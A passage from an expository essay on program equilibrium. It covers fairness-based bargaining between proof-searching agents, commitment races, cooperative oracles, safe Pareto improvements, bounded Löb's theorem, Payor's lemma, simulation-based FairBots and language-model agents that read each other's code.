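| PA+3 | 3 | Fails, because Y would have to claim exactly 2 |
| PA+4 | 3 | Fails for the same reason |
| PA+5 | 2 | Succeeds |

Y goes through the same steps with the roles reversed. On the chain, both agents claim 9 at worlds 0 and 1, 4.5 at world 2, and 3 at worlds 3 and 4. At world 5 both claim 2, which satisfies both agents' conditions, and their claims stay the same at every later world. So the result is again (2, 2).

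With a long enough list of products, agents that each favour themselves get as close as we like to the best point in the overlap of their fairness sets. The scheme doesn't depend on the scale of any player's payoffs, since rescaling one player's payoffs multiplies every product by the same number. It extends directly to more players if each player defines fairness by separate limits for each opponent.

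### Generous players

The rule works less well when both players are generous. Suppose X considers (2, 3) fair and Y considers (3, 2) fair. Then both accept every feasible outcome, and the shared ordering determines which one they choose. Each prefers an ordering that favours itself, so they may fail to agree on one.

Jessica Taylor suggested that an agent should accept only outcomes that are no better for either player than the one it considers fair. The outcomes both players accept then include a single best one, but this rule can waste everything the players were willing to give each other. In the example they get (2, 2), although both would have been happy with (2.5, 2.5). If two people are dividing a dollar and each offers all of it to the other, they both accept only the outcome where neither gets anything.

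The opening steps of the gridless scheme handle this case. With five products instead of three, the generous X tries 5/1, 5/2, 5/3, 5/4 and 5/5 times its fair share of 2. The first claim both agents can make together is 2.5, so each gets 2.5.

### How much the players must share

Unlike FairBots, bargaining agents need a shared ordering or a shared list of products, and a common source of randomness to make the feasible set convex. If they also told each other their fairness sets in advance, they could compute which outcome in the overlap of those sets has the largest product of payoffs, and play their parts in it if PA proved that the result would be fair. One participant in the discussion objected that this could require an infinite exchange of information. He would accept a natural ordering of outcomes because the players might find it in their environment as a Schelling point, an option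 that stands out to people who cannot communicate. The players could not learn the exact shapes of each other's fairness sets this way.

Another proposal replaces the ordering with random draws, so the agents don't have to agree on an order in advance. Each agent draws a long series of outcomes from its own fairness set, with a strong bias towards outcomes that are good for itself. It looks for agreement on the first outcome in one theory, on the second outcome in the next theory, and so on. The first outcome that both agents draw at the same step is likely to be close to the best point in the overlap of their fairness sets, since both agents' biases favour that region. This method requires a very large number of searches, the injectivity condition, and a common set of outcomes to draw from.

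### The incentive to commit first

In all these schemes, the players submit their programs at the same time. If X can commit before Y chooses a program, it can submit one that accepts only (3, 2). Y then gets 2 by agreeing and 0 by refusing. Y would like to do the same to X, so the two are in a commitment race, where each has a reason to commit before it knows what the other has done. If both commit to their favourite outcomes, both get 0.

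Yudkowsky's rule removes the reward for committing first, but only if others can see that an agent follows it. If X considers (2.5, 2.5) fair and Y knows that X will never accept less while Y gets more, Y gains nothing by committing to (2, 3). If Y has already committed irrevocably, X loses 2 points by refusing and can no longer change Y's program. A policy of refusing unfair offers is therefore also a commitment, and it works best when made early.

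*Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* attributes to Yudkowsky the view that superintelligent agents would be able to coordinate on Pareto-optimal outcomes and avoid such races. The post itself is less confident, and expects that agents that choose a policy in advance and keep to it whatever they learn would do worse on average in complex environments, partly because they would fail to coordinate more often. Center on Long-Term Risk's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* starts from program equilibrium and relaxes several of its assumptions to allow more realistic commitments. In the resulting model, the agents need not play a Nash equilibrium. Being able to bargain well is thus not enough to avoid a race, because each agent's best commitment depends on what it expects the others to have committed to.

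### Cooperative oracles

*Cooperative Oracles* generalizes Yudkowsky's rule to any finite number of players and removes both the grid and the proof levels. Each player chooses a probability distribution over its moves and has a set of outcomes in which it does not consider itself exploited. The procedure selects an outcome that is Pareto optimal among those in every player's set. The players consult something like a reflective oracle instead of searching for proofs. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about the behaviour of programs that can consult the same device.

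For this to work, the players' sets must have an outcome in common. The post ensures this by requiring that each player's set come from a response rule. For each outcome, the rule specifies which of the player's own distributions are acceptable responses, and the player's set consists of the outcomes where its distribution is already acceptable. The acceptable responses to each outcome must form a non-empty convex set, and the rule must have a closed graph, which is a form of continuity. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which Nash also used to prove that equilibria exist, then guarantees an outcome where every player's distribution is acceptable to that player. These outcomes form a compact set, so we can maximize the first player's payoff over it, then the second player's among the outcomes that remain, and so on, which yields a Pareto optimum.

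In one Prisoner's Dilemma, the players cooperate with probabilities p and q and get 2q − p and 2p − q, respectively. If each feels exploited whenever the other gets more, the first player finds outcomes acceptable when p ≤ q, and the second when q ≤ p. Both accept only outcomes where p = q. The best of these is the one where both players cooperate with certainty and get 1 each.

Suppose each player thinks it should cooperate only 90% of the time while the other always cooperates, which would give it a payoff of 1.1 and the other 0.8. Each player therefore limits the other's payoff to 0.8, and lowers that limit by 0.1 for each point its own payoff falls short of 1.1. In the best outcome that both accept, each cooperates with probability 23/30 and gets about 0.77. As in the earlier bargain, each player claims more than an equal share and ends up with less.

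If several Pareto optima remain, the procedure chooses one arbitrarily. This happens when the player who objects only to being exploited meets one that considers an outcome fair if and only if it cooperates. The second player cooperates, and every choice by the first is Pareto optimal. Someone in the discussion suggested applying the players' ideas of fairness again to the remaining outcomes, but that does not work in general, because after the first round a player can no longer exclude outcomes by its own choice.

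Pareto optimality is also a weak guarantee if it counts everyone's preferences. A follow-up in the *Cooperative Oracles* series adds a third player who has no moves and whose payoff is minus the sum of the other two players' payoffs. Any change that helps the first two players hurts the third, so every outcome is Pareto optimal, and the procedure could select mutual defection. The follow-up generalizes the selection rule to handle such powerless players.

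### Safe Pareto improvements

Both Yudkowsky's rule and cooperative oracles require a player to decide what it considers fair. A safe Pareto improvement instead changes the players' existing bargaining strategies so that everyone does at least as well as before, whatever those strategies were. The idea comes from Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer. In one version, the players bargain as usual, but if they fail to agree, they accept the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one.

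*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) applies this to programs that can read each other's code. These programs can renegotiate by replacing an inefficient outcome of their original strategies with one that is better for both, provided that both are willing to accept it. According to *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, a summary of the paper, the resulting strategies guarantee each player at least the payoff of its least preferred trade outcome if everyone adopts them.

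In our example, each player's lowest payoff on the Pareto frontier is 2. If X insists on (3, 2) and Y on (2, 3), renegotiation therefore replaces (0, 0) with (2, 2), which is also the outcome the fairness rule gives when both claim 3. More generally, if each player's fair outcome is on the frontier and favours that player, the fairness rule gives each player its payoff at some point on the frontier, so neither gets less than its minimum there. When two people divide a dollar, the minimum is zero for both, so neither method guarantees them anything.

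The minimum is a natural place to stop. If X agreed to replace a failed negotiation with (2, 2.5), Y would rather let the negotiation fail than accept (3, 2). If the replacement is (2, 2), Y never does better from failure than from an agreement on the frontier. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that renegotiation cannot guarantee a higher payoff than this minimum.

But replacing 0 with 2 also makes failure less bad, which might encourage a player to demand more. X could lose by offering to renegotiate if Y responds by insisting on (2, 3) where it would otherwise have accepted (3, 2). The improvement is safe only if the players bargain as though failure would still leave them with 0. The result that each player has its own incentive to renegotiate therefore depends on how the players believe others will respond to their willingness to renegotiate. A July 2026 revision of the summary softened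 its claims about how plausible the necessary assumptions are.

DiGiovanni and colleagues compare their guarantee with one from Matthew Rabin's 1991 study of players who talk before they move. If the players know each other's strategies exactly, up to randomization, each is guaranteed the same minimum payoff in a bargaining problem. This guarantee does not hold under Rabin's weaker assumption that the strategies are only rationalizable, which allows the players to be mistaken about each other.

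## Bounded proofs, Payor's lemma and other routes to cooperation

FairBot becomes an ordinary program if we limit the length of the proofs it searches for, but it is then not obvious that two FairBots cooperate, because Löb's theorem concerns proofs of any length. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version of the theorem for proofs of limited length. Critch had asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two length-limited FairBots would do, and all of them at first gave a wrong answer or an invalid argument. The usual mistake was to think that each program would wait for the other until both reached their limits and defected.

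### Löb's theorem with a length limit

Let □_k A mean that PA has a proof of A with at most k characters. Critch counts characters because a proof with few lines can still be too long for any computer to store. His proof system allows binary numerals and defined abbreviations, so writing k takes about lg k characters, where lg is the base-2 logarithm.

We cannot simply replace □ with □_k in Löb's theorem. For a fixed k, □_k A can be decided within PA by checking every text of at most k characters. If one of them is a proof of A, PA proves A, and otherwise PA proves ¬□_k A. Either way, PA proves the reflection formula □_k A → A, even when A is 0 = 1. But PA cannot prove the single statement that □_k(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 holds for every k, because that statement expresses PA's consistency.

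The bounded theorem therefore concerns a formula p(k) and a limit f(k) on proof length that grows with k. Suppose that PA proves, for all k at once, that if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k) is true. If f is computable and grows fast enough, there is a number k̂ for which PA proves that p(k) is true for all k > k̂.

How fast f must grow depends on how many characters PA needs to verify a proof. Let E(n) be a number of characters that is always enough for PA to verify a given proof of n characters. For every constant c, f(k) must eventually exceed every constant multiple of E(c · lg k). Critch estimates that E grows only linearly in a well-designed proof system. If so, it is enough for f to grow faster than every constant multiple of lg k, as (lg k)² does.

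The proof follows Löb's, with a length limit on each box. We choose two intermediate limits, g and h, so that g outgrows lg k, h outgrows E(g), and f outgrows h. If E is linear and f(k) = k, we can use g = (lg k)² and h = (lg k)³. A version of the diagonal lemma for formulas with variables gives a formula ψ(k) that replaces Löb's sentence L. Leaving out the variable k, PA proves each of these lines for all large enough k:

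1. ψ ↔ (□_g ψ → p), by the diagonal lemma.
2. □_g ψ → (□_h □_g ψ → □_f p). Applying line 1 to a particular k takes only a multiple of lg k characters. Adding proofs of ψ and □_g ψ gives a proof of p, and the total is shorter than f.
3. □_g ψ → □_h □_g ψ, because PA can check a proof of g characters in E(g) characters, which is less than h.
4. □_g ψ → p, from lines 2 and 3 and the supposition □_f p → p.
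5. ψ, from lines 1 and 4.
6. □_g ψ, because a single proof of fixed length establishes line 5 for all large k, and applying it to a particular k takes only a multiple of lg k more characters.
7. p, from lines 4 and 6.

Let p(k) be the sentence that FairBot with limit k cooperates with a copy of itself. By FairBot's definition, □_k p(k) implies p(k), so the theorem applies with f(k) = k. Two copies of FairBot therefore cooperate whenever their limit is above k̂.

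If the two programs have very different limits, the one with the smaller limit may be unable to write down its opponent's code. Critch solves this by letting the limit grow with the length ℓ of the opponent's code. An agent with parameter k must cooperate if it finds a proof of at most k + G(ℓ) characters that its opponent cooperates. He proves that any two such agents cooperate if both parameters are above some threshold and G(ℓ) > 6f(2^ℓ), where f grows more slowly than k but still meets the growth condition. The agents' code can otherwise be quite different. If E is linear, we can take f(k) = (lg k)², so G(ℓ) = 7ℓ² is enough.

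### What the bounded theorem leaves open about cost

The theorem gives no value for k̂, and it limits the length of the proofs rather than the time needed to find them. There are about 10^170 texts of 100 characters in a 50-character alphabet, and a proof about two FairBots would be much longer than 100 characters.

FairBot's search is shorter when the opponent cooperates. For k > k̂, the proof that two FairBots cooperate needs only a fixed number of characters plus a multiple of lg k, so a program that tries short texts first finds it well before reaching its limit, if that limit is large. Against DefectBot there is no such proof, so FairBot must check every text up to its limit before defecting.

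Critch also uses the result to question causal decision theory, which evaluates an action only by its causal effects. Suppose two FairBots run in separate rooms and print their moves at the same time. Neither printed move can affect the other, so the theory seems to recommend printing D. But no program can defect against a FairBot that cooperates with it, because FairBot's move depends on what the opponent's code provably does. The only way to change FairBot's move is to submit a different program.

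### Payor's lemma

Critch's later post *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb’s Theorem* (2023) presents a lemma by James Payor that can take the place of Löb's theorem in proofs of cooperation. It says that if a logic proves □(□A → A) → A, it also proves A. The proof has six lines:

1. A → (□A → A), a tautology.
2. □A → □(□A → A), from line 1 by necessitation and distribution.
3. □(□A → A) → A, the supposition.
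4. □A → A, from lines 2 and 3.
5. □(□A → A), from line 4 by necessitation.
6. A, from lines 3 and 5.

Unlike Löb's proof, this uses neither □A → □□A nor an extra self-referential sentence. The lemma therefore already holds in K.

In GL, Payor's lemma adds nothing to Löb's theorem. Line 2 of the lemma's proof is □A → □(□A → A), and the Löb axiom is its converse, so GL proves that □(□A → A) and □A are equivalent. The lemma's assumption, □(□A → A) → A, is therefore equivalent to □A → A, the assumption of Löb's theorem.

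The two results come apart in weaker logics. Consider an agent that cooperates if PA proves that its own provable cooperation would imply its opponent's. If a and b stand for the cooperation of two such agents, their definitions are

a ↔ □(□a → b) and b ↔ □(□b → a).

K proves that both cooperate:

1. a → (□b → a), a tautology.
2. □a → □(□b → a), from line 1 by necessitation and distribution.
3. □a → b, from line 2 by the second agent's definition.
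4. □(□a → b), from line 3 by necessitation.
5. a, from line 4 by the first agent's definition.

The same argument with the roles reversed gives b. K cannot prove that two FairBots, with a ↔ □b and b ↔ □a, cooperate. This is because both equations are true on a frame with a single world that sees itself if both agents defect. The Payor agents cannot both defect there, because □a → b would then be true at the only world, so the first agent would have to cooperate.

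In GL, however, a Payor agent is just FairBot. The fixed-point algorithm replaces the a inside the outer box with ⊤, which leaves □(□⊤ → b), and this simplifies to □b. *Is there only one FairBot?* makes this observation. The March 2026 post *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* had a follow-up in July by the same author, titled *My "Payorian FairBot" was just the original FairBot*.

A participant in the discussion of Critch's post shows that one direction of this equivalence needs only K4, the logic that adds □A → □□A to K. Since a is equivalent to a boxed formula, a implies □a and therefore □□a. By distribution, □(□a → b) and □□a give □b, so a implies □b. Conversely, □b implies □(□a → b), which is equivalent to a. So in K4 every Payor agent satisfies FairBot's equation, and it is unexploitable for the same reason as FairBot. Without the Löb axiom, however, FairBot's equation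 does not imply the Payor agent's. The implication fails on the frame with only one world, which is accessible from itself.

### Groups and length limits

The main theorem of *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* concerns three agents, whose proof systems may differ as long as each extends PA. Let E be the sentence that all three cooperate, and let □E now mean that all three systems prove E. Each agent cooperates if its own system proves □E → E. Together, these rules give □(□E → E) → E, and Payor's lemma then gives E. According to the post, this proof takes about 6 lines of logic, compared with about 18 for one that first proves Löb's theorem.

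One participant in the discussion noticed that these agents would also cooperate if they could prove that E is unprovable, because □E → E would then be trivially true. This rule never applies, though it seems dangerous, because a consistent theory that extends PA cannot prove that anything is unprovable in it.

This protection is weaker with length limits, because PA can prove that a sentence has no proof of a given length. An agent sketched in the discussion might avoid the problem. It cooperates if, for some i up to its limit, it finds a proof of at most i characters of the following statement: if its own cooperation has a proof of at most i + C characters, its opponent cooperates. If PA can verify within i + C characters that the agent finds such a proof and therefore cooperates, the condition in the statement is true and the opponent cooperates too. But Critch estimates that checking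 a proof of i characters takes some multiple of i characters, so a constant allowance C is probably too small.

### Payor agents on possible worlds

*Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* proves that two Payor agents cooperate, using a short argument about worlds. Suppose the first agent defects at a world w. By its definition, w sees a world u where □a is true and b is false. Since the second agent defects at u, u sees a world v where □b is true and a is false. But □a is true at u, so a must be true at v, which is a contradiction.

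The argument goes two steps beyond w, while the post's version for FairBot goes four. In the post's interpretation, u is the first agent's model of its opponent, on the assumption that the first agent provably cooperates, and v is the modelled opponent's model of the first agent. This interpretation makes the proof easier to follow, although in GL it describes the same program.

A commenter proposed SharkBot, which adds a condition meant to make it exploit unconditional cooperators without consulting DefectBot. The condition is that SharkBot's provable defection could lead its opponent to defect:

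a ↔ □(□a → b) ∧ ◇(□¬a → ¬b).

The commenter was "pretty sure" that SharkBot cooperates with FairBot and with itself. We can check this on the chain. Against FairBot, b is □a:

| | World 0 | World 1 | Worlds 2, 3, ... |
|---|---|---|---|
| SharkBot's move | D | D | C |
| FairBot's move | C | D | D |

SharkBot cooperates with FairBot, but FairBot defects and exploits it. SharkBot's condition that begins with ◇ implies that PA is consistent, so PA cannot prove that SharkBot cooperates, and FairBot defects without such a proof. SharkBot's first condition does not prevent this, because it reduces to □(□a → □a), which is always true. Against a copy of itself, SharkBot defects at every world. Adding a ◇ to an agent's definition can therefore make it exploitable and stop it from cooperating with its copies.

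### Replacing provability with probability

Abram Demski's *Comparing Payor & Löb* argues that cooperation based on Löb's theorem does not carry over well to uncertain agents. Someone can be confident that their beliefs about A are accurate while thinking A very improbable. If □ means "believes", the Löb axiom rules this out, because it implies that anyone who trusts their belief about A also believes A. Demski also objects that Löbian cooperation can depend on whether an agent uses PA or PA+1, even though an agent that considers both almost certainly sound should hardly care which it uses.

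Payor's lemma looks more promising here because its proof needs only a weaker form of the distribution axiom. Let □A mean that A has a probability of at least 90%. The distribution axiom then fails, because A and A → B can each have a probability of 90% while B has only 80%. Löb's proof needs the axiom in its general form to get from □(□L → A) and □□L to □A. Payor's proof uses distribution only in line 2, where the implication is a tautology and so has probability 1. Its consequent is therefore at least as probable as its antecedent, and line 2 still holds. The proof that two Payor agents cooperate works for the same reason.

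This is difficult because the rules must also apply to sentences about the agent's own probabilities. Demski's *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* (2023) proposes two axioms for this purpose but leaves open whether they are consistent with the rest of the theory. Later that year, Yudhister Kumar claimed in *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor’s Lemma* that the lemma holds in an existing probabilistic logic. In October 2024 Kumar added a note that the post's framing was "somewhat confused" and that readers should not take it literally. LessWrong's *Payor’s Lemma*, last edited in May 2026, still describes a probabilistic generalization only as a possibility.

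### Logics of belief that avoid Löb's theorem

Löb's theorem causes a different problem for the usual logics of knowledge and belief. Ahrenbach's *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) considers agents that can reason about sentences such as "If I know this sentence is true, then 1+1=2". We can carry out Löb's proof in any agent's logic that has such sentences along with distribution, necessitation and □A → □□A.

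The standard logics of knowledge, S4 and S5, meet these conditions once we allow self-reference, and they also have the axiom □A → A. Together with Löb's theorem, this axiom makes every sentence provable. KD45, the usual logic of belief, assumes only that beliefs are consistent (¬□⊥), not that they are true. But as we saw with Gödel's second theorem, a system that satisfies Löb's theorem and proves its own consistency is inconsistent.

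Ahrenbach concludes that one of the axioms must be dropped, and proposes two logics that combine knowledge and belief, called Reasonable and Supported Löb-Safe Epistemic Doxastic logic. In a logic of knowledge, dropping □A → □□A does not by itself prevent a contradiction, because one can be derived without Löb's theorem. Let G be equivalent to ¬□G. The axiom □G → G then implies ¬□G, and therefore G. Necessitation then gives □G, which contradicts ¬□G.

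One could also keep Löb's theorem and give up the axiom that whatever is known is true. Ahrenbach leaves giving up the axiom to future work because doing so goes against the whole history of the concept of knowledge, but notes that the agents of Barasz and colleagues cooperate with the help of Löb's theorem. If an agent's logic blocks the theorem, the usual proof that two FairBots cooperate no longer works, but the proof for two Payor agents still works if the logic keeps necessitation and distribution.

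### Cooperation by simulation

A program can also simulate its opponent instead of using proofs. Two programs that only simulate each other never finish. Oesterheld's ε-grounded FairBot avoids this by cooperating with a small probability ε without running a simulation. Otherwise, it simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move.

When two of these programs meet, each simulation starts another until one cooperates outright, which takes 1/ε runs on average. All the earlier simulations copy that move, so both players cooperate with certainty. An opponent that always defects gets 4 with probability ε and 1 otherwise, or 1 + 3ε on average. The two programs are in equilibrium if ε is at most 2/3, because defecting then earns no more than the 3 points for mutual cooperation. But they are not strictly unexploitable, since each gets only 1 − ε on average against DefectBot.

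Critch's *Acausal normalcy* (2023) argues that proofs are much more efficient than simulations because nested arguments avoid infinite recursion. This is a good objection to plain simulation, but the random choice also stops the recursion, and it doesn't require a search through exponentially many candidate proofs. Simulation loses this advantage if the opponent searches for proofs, because simulating the opponent means running its search.

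### Do the different designs cooperate with each other?

Oesterheld considers four programs: FairBot, PrudentBot, the ε-grounded FairBot, and CIMCIC, which cooperates if PA proves that its own cooperation implies its opponent's. He proves that, with suitable parameters, any two of these programs cooperate and form an equilibrium. CliqueBot, which cooperates only with exact copies of itself, does not cooperate with any of them.

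CIMCIC's rule is a ↔ □(a → b), and we saw earlier that its solution is □b. With unlimited proofs, CIMCIC is therefore another form of FairBot, which is why it cooperates with FairBot and PrudentBot.

Showing that FairBot and the grounded program cooperate with each other takes a separate argument. Let g be the sentence that the grounded program cooperates whatever its random choice. If PA proves g, FairBot cooperates. If FairBot cooperates, the grounded program either copies that move or cooperates outright, so g is true. PA therefore proves □g → g, and by Löb's theorem it proves g, so both programs cooperate.

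Oesterheld gives the grounded program a string of random bits as an extra input, so that PA can prove statements about the program's probabilities. If ε is 1/8, for example, the program cooperates outright when the first three bits are 0, and a proof in PA can treat the eight possible values of those bits as separate cases.

PrudentBot needs a change to cooperate with the grounded program, because it requires a proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot, and the grounded program cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε. Oesterheld's version requires only a proof in PA+1 that the opponent defects with probability at least θ. Both programs cooperate if θ is at most 1 − ε, but PrudentBot defects if θ is higher. With ε = 0.1 and θ = 0.95, PrudentBot gets 1.3 points on average and the grounded program gets 0.9, while mutual cooperation would give each of them 3. The designers therefore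 don't need to agree on a method, but PrudentBot's designer has to allow for opponents that sometimes cooperate at random.

### Learned programs that read each other

Large language models offer a less exact way to analyse an opponent's program. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses FairBot and Löb's theorem to motivate a method for agents that learn to act together. Such agents' policies, the rules by which they choose actions, are usually neural networks with millions of parameters, which other agents cannot interpret. The paper instead represents each policy as readable source code.

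Their algorithm, Programmatic Iterated Best Response, improves one agent's program at a time while the others stay fixed. A language model reads the opponents' code, writes a program in response, and revises it using written feedback that combines the game's payoffs with the results of tests that check whether the code runs correctly. Lin and colleagues report that the method works on several standard coordination games and on Level-Based Foraging, a cooperative grid task in which agents must coordinate their movements over many steps. They credit Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (NeurIPS 2025) with first using language models as approximate interpreters of other players' code.

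FairBot's safety and its cooperation with other FairBots both depend on proofs. A language model's judgement about a program can be wrong, so it guarantees neither safety nor cooperation. Lin and colleagues say their method relaxes the requirement for formal proof, which is a fair description as long as we do not expect the theorems to still hold.

They also attribute too much to Löb's theorem when they write that it effectively establishes a folk theorem for program games, a general result about which payoffs programs can sustain. Tennenholtz's folk theorem relies on programs that compare their source code. Oesterheld points out that none of the more robust designs is enough to prove such a theorem for every number of players. Lin and colleagues' complaint that trivial changes to the code can break program equilibrium applies to CliqueBot but not to FairBot.
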